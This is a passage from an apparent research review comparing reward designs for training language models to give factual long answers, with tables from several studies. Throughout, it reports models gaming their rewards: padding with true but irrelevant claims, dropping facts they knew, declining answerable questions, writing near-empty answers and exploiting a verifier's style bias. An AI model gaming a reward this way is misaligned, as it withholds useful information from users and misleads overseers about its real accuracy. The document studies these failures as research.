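| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

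The main model uses the third reward, which gives detail zero weight. Rewarding precision and detail without relevance gave the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but also the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Precision and the number of correct facts can therefore both rise while the answers get worse.

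The precision-only reward didn't shorten the answers here, although Chen and colleagues warn that optimizing for factuality alone can. The extra 1 in the denominator may have prevented it.

A judge that doesn't look up facts may prefer an answer full of invented details to a more careful one, so a low win rate doesn't always mean that a model's answers are irrelevant. Chen and colleagues didn't have people check the results, but they used different models to check claims and judge answers in the evaluation than in training.

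In their example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model wrote that a physician named John Watts founded the hospital on April 26, 1738, and that its emergency department had over 170,000 visits a year. The trained model correctly gave 1736 as the founding year, named no founder, and described the department only as one of the busiest in the city. It also added the hospital's address and some filler, such as a remark that the hospital's history reflected "the charitable efforts of the community".

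### A shorter replication

Amatya and colleagues retrained the same model for 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and updated only a small set of added parameters. Their first run left the relevance term out of the reward. On biographies, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On general factual questions, precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7% and supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1.

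The model in Amatya and colleagues' replication seems to have become slightly more precise by saying less, but the imitation stage may explain the lost detail. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, supported claims also fell during imitation, from 23.5 to 17.5, and recovered only during reinforcement learning. The replication may have stopped too early for that recovery. Amatya and colleagues say that their run used a tenth of the training budget and does not test the full method.

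A second run, which included the relevance term, scored within two points of the first on these questions. In both runs, the reward rose with the number of irrelevant but true claims in a biography. At least one such claim appeared in 36% of the second model's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for models that wrote full answers. On general questions, the filter removed 25% of the second model's supported claims, compared with 20% for the untrained model. Padding can raise the reward, but this short run is only weak evidence that the model learned to pad.

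### A checklist of facts the model already knows

A count of supported claims doesn't show which facts are missing. KLCF, the method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), instead rewards specific facts that the model has already shown it can state.

Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. A pipeline extracts the claims from these answers and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant details, become a checklist for that question, with about 11 items on average. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small model to estimate whether a claim is true, so the language model's training needs no searches.

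An answer can agree with a checklist item, contradict it or leave it out. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{\text{agree}}{\text{agree}+\text{contradict}+\text{missing}}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{agree}}{\text{agree}+\text{contradict}}.$$

If the Turing checklist has ten items and an answer agrees with six, contradicts one and omits three, recall is 0.6 and precision is about 0.86. A third reward, for truthfulness, averages the small model's scores over all claims in the answer, including those not on the checklist. Smaller reward terms cover general quality, length and format.

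The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of questions about Wikipedia topics, and recall on it reaches 100% when an answer contains 32 supported claims. The LongFact win rate is against the untrained model.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
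| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

The truthfulness reward alone produced the best FActScore and precision, but it almost halved recall on LongWiki. With both rewards, the model gained less precision but kept its recall. On LongFact, the truthfulness reward alone left recall slightly higher than before training, and the only sign of a problem was the win rate.

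The win rates of about 95% were against a weak baseline, a raw pretrained model given ten examples. Training an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is a better test. After training, its recall on LongWiki rose from 54.8% to 70.8% and its precision from 54.8% to 58.0%, so it stated more correct facts and a slightly larger share of its claims were correct.

A simpler reward produced much of the same improvement. Li and colleagues took another version of the model, which had already been trained on a reasoning model's answers, and trained it with FActScore plus a bonus for the number of claims. Its F1 score was 61.0 on LongWiki, 68.5 on LongFact and 24.7 on Factory, compared with 65.1, 69.2 and 24.2 for KLCF. The checklist helped on LongWiki but made little difference on the other two, although the judge preferred KLCF's answers more often on both.

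The checklist contains only facts that the base model itself generated, so the recall reward is less likely to encourage guessing. For the same reason, KLCF can't teach the model new facts. A correct fact that appeared in none of the eight answers earns no recall reward, although it can still raise the truthfulness score.

### Rubrics for what an answer should contain

A checklist can also start from the question. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) gives the example of an answer about the planets, where leaving out that there are eight has the same effect on precision and recall as leaving out that Venus is one of them, even if the user asked how many there are.

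Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash list the points that a good answer to each question should cover. A third model merged the lists into one rubric of up to 25 points and marked each as required or optional. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\, r_c/r_t & \text{if a required point is missing,}\\ 0.8 + 0.2\, o_c/o_t & \text{if all required points are covered.}\end{cases}$$

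An answer that covers every required point but no optional ones scores 0.8. Suppose the rubric for Turing has five required points and four optional ones. An answer that misses one required point scores 0.64, even if it covers all four optional ones. An answer that covers all five required points and two optional ones scores 0.9.

The combined reward is $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R_{\text{rel}}$, where $G$ is 1 if every factual sentence is supported and 0 otherwise, $C$ is coverage, and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues call this a soft combination because an answer with an error still earns credit for coverage. But such an answer can score at most 0.5, and an answer without errors scores at least 0.5, so a fully supported answer that covers little never scores below a complete answer with one mistake. Coverage matters most when all the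 answers to a question contain errors, which is common for these models.

The table shows averages over four benchmarks. "Support, detail and relevance" adapts Chen and colleagues' reward but replaces the share of supported claims with the all-or-nothing $G$, so it isn't a fair test of their method.

| Reward | Answers fully supported | Coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
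| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B**, untrained | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |
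| Coverage only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |

Both models said less when they were rewarded only for whether their claims were supported. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones.

On FACTS Grounding, where answers must follow a supplied document, the support-only reward raised Qwen's share of fully supported answers from about 44% to 81%, while the number of factual sentences per answer fell from 9.5 to 4.6. If each sentence had remained as reliable as before and errors were independent, the shorter answers alone would have raised the share to about 67% ($0.437^{4.6/9.5}$). By this rough estimate, about 60% of the improvement came from writing fewer factual sentences. For the DeepSeek model, the same calculation gives about three quarters.

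The combined reward made Qwen's individual sentences more reliable. On the same benchmark, its answers grew to about 15 factual sentences, and 58% of the answers were fully supported. At the original error rate, only 26% of answers that long would have been free of errors.

Support-only training also harmed tasks it wasn't meant to change. Qwen's win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the combined reward raised it to 29.2%. For the DeepSeek model, adding relevance to the reward greatly reduced support. With support and coverage alone, 49.9% of answers were fully supported, and coverage was 0.457, almost the same as with the combined reward. The combined reward was better only on the creative writing and checklist tasks.

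*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding coverage alone makes answers wordier and adds unnecessary or false content. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, answers from a model trained this way won 22.1% of comparisons with its starting version. When the reward also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the win rate was 74.1%.

### Caution or evasion?

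Leaving out Turing's birth year improves an answer if the model would have gotten it wrong, but deprives the reader of useful information if the model would have gotten it right. Precision goes up in both cases, so evaluators also have to check what the model could have answered.

Here is an invented example with 100 questions, 60 of which the model can answer. Both trained versions have a precision of 90%.

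| | Cautious model | Evasive model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 18 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 2 |
| Declined, though it knew | 6 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Declined, and didn't know | 34 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

A researcher can find out which questions belong in which row by asking the untrained model directly, several times. If it gives 1912 every time, it has probably learned the year, and an answer that omits it is evasive. If its answers vary, leaving out the year is reasonable. KLCF's eight samples serve a similar purpose, and its Wikipedia check can catch mistakes that the model repeats.

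It is easier to tell whether a question can be answered when the model is given a document, because the information is either there or not. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measures how often models decline to answer even though the documents contain what they need. The rate was 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 21.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 12.0% for a large Qwen3 model. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that leading models of the time also often made the opposite mistake, answering questions they should have declined. It found that larger models were hardly better, and that training for reasoning made the problem worse even as accuracy improved.

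KnowRL's reward, like RLFH's, sets a threshold for how sure a model should be before it answers. KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the chance of being right is $p$, an attempt scores $3p - 1$ on average, so declining scores higher whenever $p$ is below two thirds. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, so this one may suit medical questions but is strict for casual ones.

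By this standard, the KnowRL model's refusals on SimpleQA were mostly justified. Before training, it attempted 449 questions and got 440 wrong. Afterward, it gave only 33 wrong answers, but its correct answers fell from nine to two. It was somewhat selective, keeping 22% of its correct answers and only 8% of its attempts, but with so few correct answers the difference could easily be chance.

In a long answer, a model can usually leave out the parts it is unsure of instead of declining the whole question. *Only Say What You Know* trained models to mark each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to build the answer from the reliable ones. Qwen3-8B's average F1 score on five benchmarks rose from 65.6 to 69.1, while a method that taught it to decline whole questions lowered the score to 30.2. F1 depends on the number of supported claims as well as on precision, so leaving out the unreliable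 parts seems to have removed little useful content. However, F1 gives no credit for declining a question that the model can't answer, because a refusal scores zero, the same as an answer in which every claim is false.

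## When is one score for the whole answer enough?

One score is enough when answers are short, or when the verifier can count false claims but can't reliably locate them. In a long answer, one score gives little information about any single claim. With a separate signal for each claim or token, the model needs fewer samples to learn which words mattered, and true content isn't penalized for errors elsewhere in the answer. Both benefits require the signal to be assigned to the right words most of the time.

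A score for the whole answer can still come from checking each claim. The Turing biography, with one false claim out of eight, would get 7/8 as a graded score and 0 as a pass-or-fail score. Both scores depend only on how many claims are false, so neither changes if the verifier rejects the claim about the birth year but marks "London" as the error.

Wrong verdicts do change the score. For the replication study by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A score built on these verdicts therefore takes marks off for many true claims.

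### Noise or misplaced blame

The choice is a trade between variance and bias. Suppose an answer makes $n$ claims that are independent and equally likely to be false, and its score is minus the number of false ones. Replacing a false claim with a true one raises the score by 1. To learn this from scores alone, training has to compare answers where the claim is true with answers where it is false, and the other $n-1$ claims blur the comparison. With $N$ answers, the standard error is about

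$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{N}}.$$

For 20 claims and 8 answers this is 1.5, which is larger than the effect itself. A perfect claim-level signal avoids this noise because it judges each claim separately. But if a claim-level signal tends to blame the wrong words in the same way each time, its estimate will be off by some amount $b$, and more answers won't reduce that. The single score becomes the better guide once $N$ exceeds $(n-1)/b^2$:

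| Claims per answer | Answers needed if $b = 0.1$ | Answers needed if $b = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 44 |
| 20 | 1,900 | 211 |
| 50 | 4,900 | 544 |

Which answers count toward $N$ depends on what the model is learning. A single fact, such as Turing's birth year, comes up only in answers about Turing. The main experiment in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* sampled eight answers per question over at most four passes, so at most 32 per question. With so few answers, even a fairly biased local signal is likely to work better than a single score for the whole answer. A general habit, such as giving an exact figure when unsure, comes up across many questions, and a full run in that experiment produced about 256,000 answers. Over that many, the noise in a single score mostly averages out, while a local signal's consistent bias against the words that introduce a figure would remain.

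How often errors occur also matters. As false claims become rarer, a larger share of the claims a verifier flags are actually true, so a larger share of the penalties from sentence-level or claim-level feedback falls on true text.

In the BALTO experiments, when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on financial questions, one graded score per answer gave a better combined result (46.9) than BALTO did when it penalized whole false claims (38.6). Both used the same method of judging claims, so the main difference was where the penalties fell. BALTO also did worse than the single score when 20% of the supported tokens were mislabeled, but that comparison is less fair because no errors were added to the single score.

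Extra computing time is hardly a reason to avoid locating errors if a verifier already checks the claims. Having BALTO's verifier also identify the wrong words added 3% to its checking time, which lengthened each training step by an estimated 1%.

### What a pass-or-fail score throws away

A pass-or-fail score treats an answer with one false claim the same as an answer with ten, and GRPO gets no signal when a whole group passes or fails. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false and the model writes eight answers per question, length has a large effect:

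| Claims per answer | Answers that pass | Groups with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 98% |
| 20 | 12% | 65% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4% |

False alarms make this worse. A verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims would fail 64% of flawless answers with 20 claims.

*SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support a statement, describes the same problem and expects it in any task where an answer must get several parts right at once. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the loss of information on a different task, drawing a box around an object in a photograph. At the easiest standard, models trained on pass-or-fail rewards did as well as one rewarded for the exact overlap between its box and the correct one, but they did worse at standards stricter than their own pass mark. Sampling more attempts didn't help. The two kinds of reward also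 used different algorithms, which may explain part of the difference.

The BALTO experiments compared pass-or-fail scores with the share of true claims as ways to train models against hallucination, using the same verifier for both. Across three models, training on the share of true claims gave a better combined score in seven of eight cases. Models trained on pass-or-fail scores gave less informative answers in all cases except on questions with altered passages.

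### RLFKV: a score that falls with each wrong fact

Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, also found that a graded score worked better. Their method, RLFKV, trains models to answer financial questions from retrieved documents. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, splits each answer into facts, each with an entity, a metric, a value and a date. In one example, a document gives a company's earnings per share as of March 31, 2025, but the untrained model dates the figure May 15.

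If an answer contains $k$ facts, $E$ of them wrong, and the untrained model's answer contains $k_0$ facts, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-\eta \min(E,\,\gamma)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[k \ge k_0].$$

Here $\eta$ sets how fast the first term falls and $\gamma$ caps the number of errors that count. With an illustrative value of $\eta = 0.5$, the exponential is 1 for no errors, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. GRPO still receives one score per answer, although the method's name refers to fine-grained verification, and the score doesn't depend on where the errors are.

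The second term is meant to prevent very short answers, but it counts facts whether or not they are true. An answer that matches the untrained model's number of facts always scores above 0.5, however many are wrong, while an entirely correct answer with one fact fewer scores exactly 0.5.

The policy doesn't seem to have exploited this much. GPT-4o graded the answers for faithfulness from 0 to 100. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 86.5 to 89.5 on a public dataset and from 90.2 to 93.3 on FDD-ANT, a dataset built from real business queries. The number of facts per answer also rose, slightly on the public dataset and from 10.8 to 12.3 on FDD-ANT. Llama-3.1-8B's faithfulness score rose by 3.6 points on the public dataset and 1.6 on FDD-ANT.

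Yin and colleagues then replaced the graded faithfulness reward with a pass-or-fail one. On FDD-ANT, Qwen3-8B scored higher with the graded reward, which also leveled off sooner, within 2,000 steps. Leveling off sooner is weak evidence of faster learning, because a graded reward naturally gives a smoother curve than a series of zeros and ones. Yin and colleagues show the results only as charts, for one model and one dataset, and don't say whether the pass-or-fail version kept the second term.

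Missing dates made up 55% of the errors that remained after training. A token-level signal can't mark missing dates or other omissions, because there are no tokens to mark, but a score for the whole answer can count them like any other error.

### A reward for answers without contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* argues for the coarsest possible reward, which is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The training questions come from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. For each question, the researchers searched the web in advance, using the reference answer as the query, and stored up to ten pages. During training, a program picks the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer, and Qwen3-32B reads them alongside the whole answer in one pass. Training is two to four times faster than with VeriScore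 because the verifier doesn't check each claim separately.

An answer can pass even if it includes statements that the passages don't mention, and "I don't know" also passes. This leniency probably helps the reward work, since few long answers from a small model would pass if the passages had to support every claim.

The table compares this reward with a graded one based on VeriScore. The first two columns of numbers are error rates, so lower is better. The short answers come from two sets of factual questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

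| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B**, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Graded reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Graded reward | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

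The pass-or-fail reward reduced errors more than the graded reward in every case, although the difference was small on Qwen3-8B's long answers. It also preserved the quality of ordinary chat answers, which the graded reward lowered. Scores in mathematics and coding hardly changed with either reward.

After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's biographies contained 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything it dropped was wrong. The evaluation counted unsupported claims as errors, so the model didn't simply replace false statements with uncheckable ones, as a contradiction-only reward might encourage. On PopQA, a set of short questions, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the questions. When told to guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't removed the knowledge.

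The policy can exploit this reward by writing very short answers that contain nothing to contradict. It learned to do this when the penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight of 0.001, and raising the weight to 0.003 prevented it. The main experiment used 0.003 for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger one, so the safe value may depend on the model.

An independent test found much less difference between the rewards. *Only Say What You Know* trained four models with each and compared their VeriScore F1:

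| Model | Untrained | Graded reward | Pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Neither reward helped the two smaller Qwen models. In the new test, Qwen3-8B's F1 on biographies went from 39.9 to 40.1 with the pass-or-fail reward. This is hard to reconcile with the original biography results, because cutting wrong claims while keeping correct ones should raise F1 noticeably. The researchers used the two rewards as baselines for a different method, so they may have tuned them less carefully. They also didn't repeat the tests of general skills, so the evidence that the pass-or-fail reward preserves those skills still comes only from the original paper.

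### Why a coarse score may be harder to game

GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group, which can turn tiny differences into large ones. Suppose eight answers contain no errors, and a judge gives four of them 9.0 and the other four 9.1 because of their style. Their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the first four had failed and the other four had passed. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight would pass and the difference in style would not affect training.

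A further experiment in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* supports this explanation. When the same verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10, the policy learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains models for empathetic conversation, also reports that turning a continuous reward into a discrete one delayed this kind of exploitation.

But a coarse score isn't enough by itself. When the researchers turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a cutoff of 0.5, answer quality still suffered. Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted led the model to make true but less relevant statements. So the advantage of their method seems to come from both judging the answer as a whole and using a pass-or-fail score.

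The drift penalty may explain why pass-or-fail training preserved correct claims here but reduced informativeness in the BALTO experiments. The GRPO objective in Li and colleagues' paper has no such penalty. Their verifier also failed answers that contained unsupported statements, which further favors answers with fewer claims.

### How fair are the comparisons?

The comparison between BALTO and its graded GRPO baseline is one of the fairest tests of whether the location of feedback matters. Another result supports BALTO's advantage without relying on the training verifier. On MT-RAG, a set of conversations with supplied documents, BALTO's answers overlapped more with reference answers, with a ROUGE-L score of 28.4, compared with 26.3 for the baseline and 23.6 before training. But the size of the benefit varies widely. For Llama-3.1-8B, BALTO's lead in the combined score was 17.9 points on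 RAGTruth and only 1.1 on the financial questions.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* used different models for training and evaluation, which is better than using one model for both. But its two main rewards differ in what they check as well as in how finely they score. The graded reward retrieves evidence for each claim, so its verifier could read about 31,000 tokens of evidence in total for a biography with 30 claims. With the pass-or-fail reward, the verifier could read about 4,100.

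The researchers also stopped the graded run after 1,000 steps instead of 2,000 because it was harming other skills. More training might have reduced the model's errors further, but it would probably have harmed those skills more. As described, the graded reward also lacked the relevance term that had helped Chen and colleagues' model, so a stronger graded baseline was possible.

Experiments that change which parts of an answer receive feedback often change the type of feedback too, as Wu and colleagues' did. Most of the models in these comparisons have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may have learned more of the correct alternatives and make fewer errors, which would affect both sides of the tradeoff between scoring whole answers and scoring their parts.

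The choice of evaluator can also matter more than the choice of reward. In Amatya and colleagues' replication, training with Chen and colleagues' single score gave a precision of 34.2% on biographies, almost the same as training with FactAlign's sentence labels. Checking the claims against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for every method that wrote full answers. These were short runs with one repetition each, so they don't show that the methods are equally good, but a lead of two or three points under a single evaluator is weak evidence that one method is better.

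### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would have one verifier list the claims in each answer, judge them and mark the wrong words. Every version of training would use the same verdicts and differ only in how it turned them into rewards:

| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 if no claim is false, otherwise 0, for the whole answer |
| Count | A penalty for each false claim, spread over the whole answer |
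| Located | The same total penalty, placed on the words marked as wrong |
| Displaced | As above, but with 10%, 30% or 50% of the penalties moved to other words |

Comparing the first two versions would show how much a graded score helps, and comparing the second and third would show how much the location of the feedback helps. The displaced version keeps the same verdicts, so it would measure only the harm from putting penalties in the wrong place. Moving penalties at random would mostly add noise, so some runs should move them consistently, for example to the start of the sentence. Repeating the experiment with penalties only for contradicted claims would separately test the effect of the kind of feedback.

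Each version would need the same number of sampled answers and equally careful tuning of its learning rate and drift penalty. Repeating the experiment several times would show how much results vary by chance. A different verifier and human readers should judge the final answers, and the report should include the number of supported claims and how often people prefer each model's answers.

The experiment should cover short answers with about five claims and long ones with about 50. If the argument about variance and bias is right, located penalties will help most in long answers. As more penalties are consistently placed on the wrong words, located penalties should start to do worse than the count, and this should happen sooner for short answers.

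Such an experiment takes little compute with small models. Li and colleagues report that one pass through the training data takes about 30 minutes on 16 GPUs for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Repeating the experiment with a much larger model would take far more compute, but a single comparison between the count and located versions would be enough to show whether the benefit of location holds at that size.
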